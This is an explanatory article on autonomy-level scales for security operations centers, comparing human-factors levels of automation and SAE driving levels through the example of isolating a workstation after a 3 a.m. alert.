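# Autonomy-level frameworks for security operations centers

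## What a security operations center does and what an autonomy level describes

A security operations center (SOC) consists of a team and the tools it uses to monitor an organization's computers and networks, investigate signs of attack and respond to real attacks. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for government, calls it the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response" in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). Organizations can run their own SOC or buy the service from an outside provider.

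Software already does part of this work, and vendors now sell AI agents that can carry an investigation through to a response. An autonomy level is a numbered step on a scale of how independently such a system may act, from recommending an action to containing an attack without human help. Vendors, analysts and researchers have published many of these scales, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. A SOC manager needs to learn from a level who may decide on an action, who may stop it, and who is accountable for it.

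### One alert, from detection to response

Suppose a security alert fires at 3 a.m. on an accounts employee's workstation. Someone, or some program, has run an administrative tool that can copy saved passwords, and the workstation has then connected to an address nobody in the company has used before. A person or software must now decide whether to isolate the workstation, or cut it off from the network.

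The alert may have come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each computer, records what programs do and can contain the machine on command. It may instead have come from a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a cyber security agency, defines a SIEM in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) as software that collects logs from across a network and analyzes them against rules and a baseline of normal activity.

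The next step is triage, a quick judgment about whether the alert deserves attention and how soon. The number of alerts makes this hard. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The share of false alerts is less certain, because the paper gives "up to 99%" in one place and as much as 80% in another, and both are upper bounds, not typical rates. Still, an analyst who opens the 3 a.m. alert has some reason to expect a false alarm.

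Investigation means finding out what happened. The analyst looks up who was logged in, whether the IT department uses that tool, and whether other computers have contacted the same address. The answers can stay ambiguous for a while. Attackers often use legitimate tools already on the system, a technique ASD describes as "living off the land", so the same log entries could come from an intruder or from a technician doing maintenance at night. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. It can take over much of the investigation by querying the logs, choosing the next query based on the results, and writing up a conclusion.

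Someone then has to decide what to do, and a person or software has to do it. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, an analyst using its endpoint product selects "Isolate device", types a comment and confirms. The analyst's account needs access to the device's group and a role that covers remediation. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can issue the command instead. It runs playbooks, which are prewritten sequences of response steps, when set conditions hold. In a companion publication, ASD (2025) gives isolating the source of an event as its example of such a step. Unattended isolation therefore doesn't require an AI agent. Whoever writes a playbook chooses the steps in advance, while an agent chooses them during the incident.

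### The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong isolation

Delay gives an intruder time to move beyond the first computer. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between initial access and movement onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The period starts before any alert fires, and the average can only include intruders who moved to another system. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

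Defenders are often slower than that. *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto* (Shuja, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of 739 cybersecurity leaders in which teams took an average of 56 minutes to first act on an alert and about 70 minutes to investigate it fully. If the intruder and the team each take the average time, the intruder has been on a second computer for nearly half an hour before the team acts. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different organizations and were both publicized by companies that sell faster response. But the gap is wide enough that a SOC where people fully investigate every alert will sometimes isolate the workstation after the attacker no longer needs it.

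A wrong isolation usually does less harm. The workstation loses network access but stays connected to the security service, so analysts can keep examining it. Microsoft notes that they can reconnect it to the network at any time. If a technician's maintenance job caused the 3 a.m. alert, the job fails and someone calls to complain.

Microsoft also lists cases where isolation causes more serious problems. A device might not recover from isolation if its organization routes traffic through web proxies. A device behind a full VPN tunnel, which sends all its traffic through one encrypted connection, loses contact even with the security service. If an isolated Windows machine stops responding, a script can force its release, but the script works only on one specific device and expires after three days. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off every virtual machine on it, so a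 single command can take many systems offline. Trend Micro, another maker of endpoint software, warns that response actions on critical machines could obstruct key operations, and recommends excluding such machines from certain actions.

According to ASD, a badly configured or neglected SOAR platform may also mistake regular behavior for an incident, isolate it automatically and disrupt services. The agency adds that platforms sometimes sit unused, at significant expense, because staff distrust automated response or lack the skill to set it up.

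The main difference between the two errors is that an analyst can normally release a wrongly isolated workstation, but nobody can recall stolen data. This favors isolating an ordinary workstation early, even on moderate evidence. The argument is weaker for more important machines, and it assumes that the software has an accurate record of which machine is which.

### Where a person can stand

A SOC that wants software to help with the 3 a.m. decision can involve its staff at several different points in the process. The easiest way to tell these options apart is to ask what happens to the workstation when no staff are awake.

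| Where the person stands | How the isolation comes about | If nobody answers at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | An analyst investigates, decides and isolates; software supplies the alert | The workstation stays connected |
| Approving a suggestion | Software recommends isolation and waits for a yes | The workstation stays connected |
| Vetoing within a time limit | Software gives notice that it will isolate in, say, five minutes unless someone objects | The workstation goes offline |
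| Handling exceptions | Software isolates machines that fall within its operating limits and refers the rest to a person | An ordinary workstation goes offline; a server outside the limits stays connected |
| Auditing afterwards | Software isolates, and a person reads the record later | The workstation goes offline |

Operating limits are the written conditions under which a system may act alone, such as "employee workstations only, and no more than five in one incident".

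Approval and veto are easy to confuse because each gives one person one button, but if that person doesn't respond, the isolation goes ahead only under a veto. A veto's usefulness also depends on its time limit. Five minutes is plenty for an analyst at a desk but close to useless for an on-call manager who has to wake up, log in and read the evidence.

Two common phrases cover part of this range. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The second phrase covers a veto, and it also covers exception handling if someone actually watches the routine isolations. Auditing fits neither phrase very well, because the person who reads the log at nine in the morning can release the workstation but could not have stopped the isolation.

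Official advice favors human approval for serious actions but leaves SOC managers to decide whether isolating a workstation at 3 a.m. needs it. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (ASD, 2026) tells organizations to use human-in-the-loop approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolation changes a computer's state, so read literally, the advice requires someone to approve it. But ASD also lists running several playbooks at once at machine speed as a useful role for AI, while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions, and isolating one workstation is hardly high impact. By July, ASD (2026) was recommending human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", with no mention of state changes. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes joint guidance from several agencies that calls for approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network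 egress (traffic leaving the network) and deletion of critical records.

### Authority, autonomy, accountability and capability

Authority is what a person or system may decide or do. A SOC needs its authority in writing because, as the security training institute SANS puts it in the podcast episode *Strategy 2*, the SOC is responsible for protecting systems that it does not own. A workstation, for example, may belong to the accounts department. MITRE recommends a charter, signed by executives, that sets out the SOC's function, scope and authorities. If software is allowed to isolate a machine, that authority must come from that charter.

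Autonomy is how independently a system may use the authority it has. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Capability is how well the system does the work, which researchers usually measure with standard sets of test tasks called benchmarks. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a deliberate design choice and argue that developers can set it separately from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple, well-scoped task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. It cites Feng and colleagues in calling for a separate measure of how much user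 involvement an agent requests.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an action and its results. ASD holds that AI should support, not replace, human accountability for security outcomes.

Capability, authority, autonomy and accountability do not always go together. An experienced analyst has capability without authority if they are sure that a workstation is compromised but their account lacks the role that permits isolation. An agent whose account has that permission has authority but very little autonomy if the product waits for a person to click before isolating a machine. An agent that reads logs and works through every alert until morning unsupervised, but can change nothing, has a great deal of autonomy but narrow authority. If a playbook isolates the wrong machine while the SOC manager is asleep, the manager may be accountable for a decision that no person made that night.

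Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomy from agency, which they describe as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and which the agent's tools limit. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agent design in regulated settings, uses the same two dimensions and stresses that they vary independently. Agency in this sense is close to authority, but an agent may have the means to do something it isn't permitted to do. For example, an administrator in a hurry can give an agent an account that can isolate every server in the company, when the charter and the SOC's policy cover only workstations. Nobody may notice the mismatch until the agent uses the account.

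Product settings can mislead in the same way, because a setting's label may describe only some of the product's automated actions. Microsoft's endpoint product lets an administrator assign an automation level to each group of devices. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, "Full" means that the software remediates threats automatically, with an option to undo, and one of the "Semi" settings is described as "require approval for all folders". An administrator who chose "Semi" could reasonably expect any containment to wait for a person's approval. But Microsoft states that at the "Semi" level a separate feature, automatic attack disruption, can contain a device during an attack without manual approval. To exclude a group of devices from automated containment, the administrator must choose "no automated response", which Microsoft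 advises against for all but a few devices.

### Why the scales appeared

Level scales emerged in a market where the word "autonomous" no longer distinguished one product from another. GigaOm, an analyst firm, applies "autonomous SOC" to products that combine SIEM and SOAR functions, which SOCs already use. The vendor SentinelOne, in *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination*, defines the term as a staged journey in which machines increasingly augment the human team. Another vendor, Expel, uses it for a theoretical model in which AI handles detection, investigation and response from end to end with minimal human involvement. Expel's *AI SOC vs. autonomous SOC vs. AI-augmented SOC* adds that nobody runs this in production in any meaningful sense. The term therefore covers both products a buyer can install this year and a system that does not exist. Newer names are not much clearer. Vectra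 AI's *Agentic SOC explained* counts six analyst firms covering the category under five different labels.

Shuja, who runs a company that sells one of these systems, writes that dozens of vendors claim an "AI-powered SOC", with products that range from simple grouping of alerts to unattended response. The analyst firm Gartner calls the worst cases "agent washing", which means putting an AI-agent label on an existing product that has no real ability to act as an agent. Shuja adds that buyers had no common terms for how much autonomy they wanted, what oversight it should have, or what measurements would show that it worked. Like several others, Shuja proposes a numbered scale modeled on the levels of driving automation.

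Expel suggests that buyers instead ask what share of incidents needs human review, which decisions need a person's approval before execution, and whether anyone can remove or bypass that approval step. Buyers can infer the answers from a level number only if the scale's definition of that level specifies them.

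## Levels of automation in human-factors research

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, defined numbered levels of automation decades before vendors applied the idea to SOCs. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often mechanical arms, that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to handle an unfamiliar job on the seabed alone, so designers had to divide the work between a human operator and a computer. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

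### The ten steps applied to host isolation

The table paraphrases the 1978 steps and applies each one to the workstation that set off the 3 a.m. alert.

| Step | Division of work in 1978 | The 3 a.m. workstation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | An analyst investigates, decides and clicks "Isolate device" |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Software lists isolating the machine, disabling the account or watching for longer; the analyst picks |
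| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | Software lists the same options and recommends isolation; the analyst may pick another |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | Software settles on isolation; the analyst issues the command or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | Software prepares the isolation and runs it when the analyst clicks "Approve" |
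| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | Software gives notice and isolates the machine unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | Software isolates the machine and pages the analyst |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | Software isolates the machine; the analyst learns of it by searching the log |
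| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | Software isolates the machine and pages the analyst only if its own rules rate the event as important |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | Software decides whether the alert needs any response, isolates the machine if so, and may tell nobody |

Later versions of the scale differ from the original at the low end. In the original, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the computer still carries out the decision at the lowest levels, so an analyst who clicks a button in the endpoint console is at step 1. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, instead describe step 1 as "no automation", which would better fit someone unplugging the network cable by hand. Suggesting a single action is step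 3 in the 1978 list but step 4 in the 2000 version that most people now reproduce. A vendor that claims "level 4" on this scale should say which version it means.

### Steps 5, 6 and 7

At step 5, the software has already chosen the action, and the analyst controls only whether it starts. The wait for approval has no upper limit. If the team is as slow as the average in Shuja's survey, a step 5 product can wait most of an hour to act, even if it produced its recommendation in seconds.

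At step 6, the isolation goes ahead if the analyst doesn't respond, so the veto period sets the longest possible delay. Sheridan and Verplank's version gives the human "plenty of time" to stop the action, while the 2000 version allows only "a restricted time to veto". A five-minute warning to a sleeping manager meets the later definition but hardly the earlier one, and in practice it works like step 7 with a short delay. A period long enough for that manager to respond could also give an intruder time to reach a second computer.

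At step 7, the analyst can no longer prevent the software from isolating a workstation and can only reverse the isolation afterward. This matters little for an ordinary workstation, which the analyst can usually reconnect. But if the software wipes a disk, the analyst is notified and can't undo it. Both actions are at step 7 because the scale measures how the human takes part, not how much damage the action can do. The notification is still useful, because at step 8 the analyst may not learn of a mistaken isolation until the workstation's user complains.

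None of the ten steps specifies who "the human" is. There was little need to with one operator and one vehicle. In a SOC, a junior analyst, the SOC manager or someone in the department that owns the workstation could approve isolating it, and the product would be at step 5 in every case.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred work that was either entirely human or fully automated, and showed little interest in the arrangements in between. The survey measured preferences, so it can't show which arrangement leads to better decisions, but it suggests that a SOC introducing approvals or vetoes should expect some resistance from its staff.

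### A separate level for each function

The ten steps mostly describe how a choice is made and carried out, with little about who gathered or interpreted the evidence. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addressed this by dividing a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

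Consider a SOC that has bought an AI agent for investigations but lets only its analysts respond:

| Function | What happens after the 3 a.m. alert | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Endpoint software and the SIEM collect records from every computer without being asked | High |
| Analyzing information | The agent queries the logs, compares the workstation with others and writes up what it found | High |
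| Selecting an action | An analyst reads the write-up, which recommends nothing, and decides what to do | Low |
| Implementing the action | The analyst finds the machine in the console and isolates it | Low |

Rating this SOC on a single scale is misleading. If the high functions score 10 and the low ones 1, the average is 5.5, halfway between the approval and veto levels, and this SOC uses neither. A different SOC might run a playbook that isolates any machine as soon as one detection rule fires, without investigation. That SOC would be low on analysis and high on selecting and implementing. It is much more likely to isolate a technician's machine by mistake because it acts without investigating, and the four separate ratings make this easy to see.

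Some tools outside security have the same profile as the first SOC. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual moments in a client's nonverbal behavior. The paper rates it at level 10 for acquiring and analyzing information and level 1 for the other two functions, because the coach alone interprets the moment and decides what to ask next. A cockpit warning of "pull up!", by contrast, rates level 4 on selecting an action because it suggests one. By the same reasoning, a security alert that only displays an unusual connection rates level 1 on selecting an action, and adding "isolate this host" raises it to level 4.

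A low automation rating for action selection doesn't guarantee that the analyst judges independently. If the agent chose which logs to query and wrote the summary, the analyst is judging evidence that the agent selected. Parasuraman and colleagues recognized this kind of effect, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new coordination demands. They therefore made the consequences for human performance their main criterion for choosing a level. Their secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and how much harm the outcomes could cause. The harm criterion favors a higher level for isolating workstations than for isolating servers.

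### What the one-column table left out

Few people who cite the ten steps reproduce the original layout. The 1978 table listed the human's functions and the computer's functions side by side, with arrows between them. Read that way, step 5 is an exchange. The computer finds the options, selects isolation, and sends the selection to the human. Once the human approves it, the computer starts the action.

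The 2000 paper reduced this to a single column, and the short version spread. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* adapts a copy in which the computer is the subject of the entries, as in "The computer narrows the selection down to a few." This version omits the human's functions and the arrows. Those parts would prompt a SOC manager to ask what an approval request contains, who receives it and how the answer gets back to the software. The 2000 paper also introduced the four functions, its main contribution, which readers miss if they take only the table.

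### The objection that levels do not design joint work

In 2017 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich objected that levels divide tasks between a person and a machine but do little to help anyone design the work they do together. For example, two products can both be at step 5 when one displays only a workstation's name and an "Approve" button, while the other also displays the evidence, the agent's confidence, its record on similar alerts and the business process that will stop if the workstation goes offline. Only the second gives an analyst enough information to make a reasoned decision.

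Their alternative, called coactive design, starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines on a team rely on one another. Designers begin with an interdependence analysis, in which they break the job into tasks and list the capacities each task requires. For each capacity, they rate whether each team member could do the work alone, could do it with some risk of error, would need help or could not do it at all. They then ask how the other members could help, and design the system to support the useful combinations.

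Suppose that one of the tasks is ruling out legitimate maintenance. The agent can check the change calendar, but it can't know that a technician phoned the service desk ten minutes ago to report an unscheduled job. The analyst can know that, but can't check the calendar against every alert. Neither is fully reliable alone, so the design has to let them combine what they know. Johnson and colleagues name three properties that make this possible:

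- **Observability** means that team members can see the relevant parts of one another's status and knowledge. The agent shows that it found no scheduled maintenance and is treating the activity as hostile.
- **Predictability** means that each member's actions are regular enough for the others to plan around. The analyst knows that the agent isolates employee workstations and never touches servers.
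- **Directability** means that members can influence what the others do. The analyst enters "maintenance until 4 a.m." and the agent holds off.

*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a literature review, sets out sixteen requirements for automated tools. Several would make a tool more observable, such as disclosing its confidence in each recommendation and the options it rejected. Disclosing its past reliability would also help analysts predict its behavior. But none of the sixteen would let analysts stop or redirect a tool in the middle of an action, so directability is largely missing. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of AI for handling alerts, distinguishes between automation, augmentation (software assists and a human decides) and collaboration (each side adapts to the other). It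 finds that research has concentrated on the first two and that collaboration is "largely unrealized".

### Kaber's defense and the replies

Johnson and colleagues were replying to David Kaber, an industrial engineer whose paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber had a professional interest in levels of automation because he and Mica Endsley had tested a taxonomy of them in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). That paper treated intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so they would still understand the situation when they had to step in.

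According to EE World, Kaber acknowledges in the opening paper complaints that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes" and do not address the right design question. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, report that Kaber also accepted that experiments testing the levels had produced conflicting results. They say Kaber still kept the concept because levels are handy and researchers have nothing better ready to offer designers. Kaber's remedy was to describe each level in more detail, including its effects on the operator's performance, workload and awareness of the situation.

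Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons. They question how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and they argue that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a faulty concept. Their best evidence comes from aviation, where a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had begun with rigid, explicit levels for cockpit automation. After using the levels, the airlines concluded that they "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that have no natural order. The airlines then changed their policies to let pilots choose the right combination for the situation.

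SOC products can have the same structure, as Microsoft's separate remediation and attack disruption features show. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that separate scales for separate functions might describe such systems better. But they warn that each added distinction makes the model more specific to one system and less useful to designers for making general predictions.

Other contributors defended parts of the approach. Wickens, who had co-written the four-function model, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber's summary of the debate in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Endsley still found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more design factors. Sheridan doubted that anyone could make a science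 of dividing functions between people and machines, and has written elsewhere that the original scale was never intended as design guidance. If so, some of the criticism addresses a use that Sheridan and Verplank did not propose.

By 2019 Kaber was recommending that designers use levels of automation at the concept stage, to identify workable divisions of labor, and coactive design during detailed design and testing. This is a sensible compromise for people building a system. But a SOC that buys a finished product comes in after those stages are over. Its manager can ask the vendor for the level of automation, but also needs to see the approval screen, test the stop control and find out what the agent does when an analyst corrects it.

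### What SOC scales kept

Most SOC scales kept the single ladder and dropped the four functions. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, define five levels, from 0 to 4, modeled on the driving scale. They describe level 1 mainly in terms of analysis, with AI prioritizing alerts and recommending what to investigate. At level 2, software proposes a response and waits for approval of critical actions. At level 3, agents carry out defined tasks, including isolating compromised computers, and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. The scale therefore grades different functions at different levels. A SOC whose agent investigates every alert on its own but can't isolate anything has no obvious place on it, because the agent's analysis goes well beyond level 1 while its role in the response doesn't reach level 2.

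The ladder also has no veto step between approval and action by exception. Level 3 is labeled "Human-in-the-Loop", but analysts don't approve its routine isolations, so a manager who read only the label would wrongly assume that they do.

Commercial scales often assign a single number to an even larger unit. AirMDR's *Augmented, Automated, or Autonomous SOC* sorts whole teams into five categories by how much automation they use, starting with "Manual". Security Risk Advisors' *AI Automation Levels in Security Operations* advises SOC leaders to pick the level that suits their goals, comfort and operating model.

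*Humans and Automation*, a review of SOC research, is a partial exception. It distinguishes the degree of automation, which is the number of processes a SOC automates, from the level, which is how independently each process runs. For example, two SOCs could both automate detection and response, but at different levels if one only lists possible responses and the other isolates the workstation and gives the analyst a chance to intervene. At least one newer framework, laid out as a matrix, goes further by again giving each function its own level.

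## Driving-automation levels and what they leave out in a SOC

Many SOC scales take their numbers, and some take their level names, from J3016, a standard for cars. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first published it in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, appeared in September 2026. It keeps the same six levels but has plainer descriptions that mention the driver. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary".

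SAE International warns that these short descriptions do not define the levels. The table follows the fuller definitions in the previous edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level and 2021 name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
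| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

### How the driving levels work

The first two columns of duties make up most of what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing a destination or departure time.

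Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who handles "object and event detection and response", which means watching the road and responding to what happens on it. A Level 2 car can steer and brake for miles, but the driver has to notice whatever the system can't recognize. At Level 3 the system does all the watching, and the person may look away.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for. At Level 3 the system prompts a "fallback-ready user" to take over. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. This condition is a stable stop, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

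Those conditions are called the operational design domain, the driving equivalent of operating limits. They can cover road type, weather, speed and time of day. A level means little without its operational design domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore treats the levels as categories, not a ranking, and rules out fractions such as 2.5.

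Driving-automation levels apply to individual features, so one car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking. The car's level at any moment depends on which feature is on. The manufacturer assigns each level based on what it designed the feature to do, because no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. The level determines the person's role even if the person neglects it, so someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still its fallback.

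The level also indicates how quickly a person can stop the system. Features at Levels 1 to 3 switch off immediately on request, while those at Levels 4 and 5 may wait, for instance until the car is out of a tight curve.

### The whole task in a SOC

The closest SOC equivalent of the driving task is everything between an alert and its closure, including triage, investigation, the decision, containment, cleanup and returning the machine to service. Deciding which systems matter most and how much risk to accept would fall outside the task, just as choosing a destination falls outside the driving task. An agent that investigates an alert but leaves an analyst to isolate the machine would do only part of the task.

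The comparison with driving weakens when a SOC takes several actions at once. A car has one set of controls, and SAE International assumes that a user engages its features one after another. A SOC may be isolating a workstation, disabling an account, blocking an address and deleting a phishing message from hundreds of mailboxes at the same time. Software might isolate the workstation on its own but need approval to disable the account. Each action could have its own level, as each feature in a car does, but the SOC as a whole has no single level.

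Like the ten-step scale, the driving levels do not account for how easy an action is to undo, so two response features can share a level even if one should never run unattended.

The SAE levels also fit playbooks poorly. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. Much like emergency braking, an isolation playbook waits for a trigger, acts once and leaves the rest to a person. By analogy it would be at Level 0, although it can take a computer offline without asking anyone. The exclusion makes sense in a car because a driver is present and driving throughout. At night, a SOC may have nobody at the desk, and the playbook's brief action may be the most important decision made there.

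The driving standard also assumes a manufacturer that designs the feature, sets its limits and tells people how to use it. SOC customers do some of this work themselves when they edit playbooks, grant permissions and decide which machines to exempt, so a vendor's design intent may not describe the product that is running.

### The fallback at 3 a.m.

SAE International requires a fallback-ready user to be qualified, able to drive and receptive to a request to take over. The standard compares a receptive user to a person who notices a telephone ringing without having been listening for it. An analyst on the night shift meets all three conditions. An on-call manager asleep at home is a harder case, because a phone call may wake them, but the driving standard treats sleep as a failure to perform the role. A vendor could still apply the "Level 3" label, because it describes the system's design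 rather than whether anyone responds to a request.

A Level 4 system does not need a manager to be awake to take over, but it does need a safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, but if a SOC agent stops working, the intruder can carry on. The closest equivalent in a SOC is isolating the affected machine, which is a good default for an ordinary workstation. For a server that processes payments, isolation and inaction could both cause serious harm. A SOC would have to choose a default for each class of machine before "Level 4" meant much, and some machines may have no acceptable default.

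### The time a handover takes

A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the person to take over. That person is usually behind the wheel and can look up at the road, but an analyst has to open the case, read the evidence and work out what the agent has already done. The teams in Shuja's survey took most of an hour on average just to begin. A SOC that copies Level 3 without stating a response time also copies its assumption of a quick handover, which is the part that fits a SOC least well.

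Inagaki (2018) worked with Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the original ten-step scale, to examine what happens if the driver does not respond. They adapted that scale to compare four kinds of takeover request. In their comparison, *p* is the probability that the driver takes over, *a* is the benefit if they do, *b* is the benefit if the car instead brings itself to a safe stop, and *c* is the harm if nobody is driving. Where the driver can refuse, *v* is the probability of a refusal.

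| Request to the driver | Without a takeover | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take over now | Automation switches off at once | As in the next row, with lower *p* and *a* |
| Take over within a time limit | Automation switches off when time runs out | *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Take over within a time limit, or refuse | A refusal leads to a safe stop; after silence, automation switches off | *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c* |
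| Take over; automation stays on until the driver is driving | Car continues toward a safe stop | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* |

The rows follow Inagaki and Sheridan's ranking, from worst to best. The last design beats the plain time limit by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), so its advantage grows as drivers become less likely to respond. Inagaki concluded that Level 3 with a plain time limit is irrational, and that the best design matched neither Level 3 nor Level 4 in the 2016 edition of J3016.

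The 2021 edition largely closes that gap. One of its Level 4 examples is a highway feature that alerts the person in the driver's seat and stops safely if they don't respond. A feature that can manage the stop only in some circumstances remains at Level 3. SAE International adds that a Level 3 vehicle may have a separate function that stops it in its lane when nobody takes over. But the taxonomy doesn't cover this function, and you can't tell from the level number whether a car has it.

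The same calculation applies when an agent hands a case to an on-call analyst, and the result depends partly on the machine. Let *c* be the harm from leaving the intruder alone, and *b* the value of letting the agent contain the attack. For an ordinary workstation, *b* is probably positive, so the agent should keep the case until a person has accepted it. For a critical server, isolating it by mistake could do so much damage that *b* is negative. If that damage is greater than *c*, the ranking reverses, and the agent should leave the server alone even if nobody answers.

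### Operating limits and an attacker

Level 3 and 4 driving features have to monitor their own operating limits and run only within them. In one of SAE International's examples, a highway feature needs visible lane lines. It can handle a short faded stretch, but prompts the person to take over when the lines disappear for longer. Fog and worn paint can be hard to predict, but they don't change in response to the car's rules.

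Intruders respond to a SOC's rules. Suppose an agent may isolate only employee workstations, and no more than five in one incident. An intruder who knows this can set off alerts on five unimportant workstations to use up the limit, then use a sixth at an hour when the on-call manager is slow to answer. The intruder can also alter records that the limits depend on, such as the asset inventory. The agent will leave a workstation alone if the inventory lists it as a server, and may take a server offline if it is listed as a workstation.

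An intruder can also succeed by staying inside the limits, for example by using the company's own administrative tools, which may make them look like a technician. An intruder who switches off logging removes data the agent relies on, much as a self-driving car relies on lane lines. A SOC therefore has to test its limits against people who are trying to get around them, and keep the underlying records where an intruder can't edit them. Its agent should treat a sudden loss of data as both a possible sign of attack and a reason to hand over to a human.

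Level 5 has the weakest counterpart in a SOC. A Level 5 car can drive in any road conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage, though it may still stop in a snowstorm too severe for a person to drive in. What a skilled analyst can handle is not a stable benchmark, because skilled analysts miss intrusions and the difficulty of their work depends on who is attacking.

### Criticism of the driving levels

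Some of the problems with the levels already exist in driving, before anyone applies them to security. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) reviewed criticism of J3016 in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* and held a workshop with seven experts from research, industry and government. They found that people treat the levels as a ranking, although the standard defines them as categories. Carmakers advertise "Level 2+", which suggests something close to Level 3, although the driver still has to supervise. The review cites Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe (2020), who argue that the levels imply steady progress toward replacing people, with more automation always better.

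Kim and colleagues also object that one number combines what the system can do, and where, with what the person must do. They would describe these separately. Their workshop was small and entirely European, but the same problem arises in a SOC, where a manager needs to know both which machines an agent can isolate and who must be available when it does.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticized both the levels and the people who misquote them. When he announced an *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021), he complained that statements about the standard are often wrong, even in other standards and in regulations. His Streetsblog USA op-ed, *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), describes a survey that graded the public against the "SAE definition of self-driving". SAE International discourages the term "self-driving" because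 its meaning varies. It avoids "autonomous" for similar reasons, although SOC vendors who borrow its levels often use that word.

Koopman (2021) also argued that the levels, even when read correctly, may be the wrong description for anyone except the engineers who design the systems. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) proposed an alternative that starts from the responsibilities of the person in the car. Canellas and Haga (2020) went further in *Unsafe At Any Level*, calling the levels used by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA a liability for both vehicle design and regulation.

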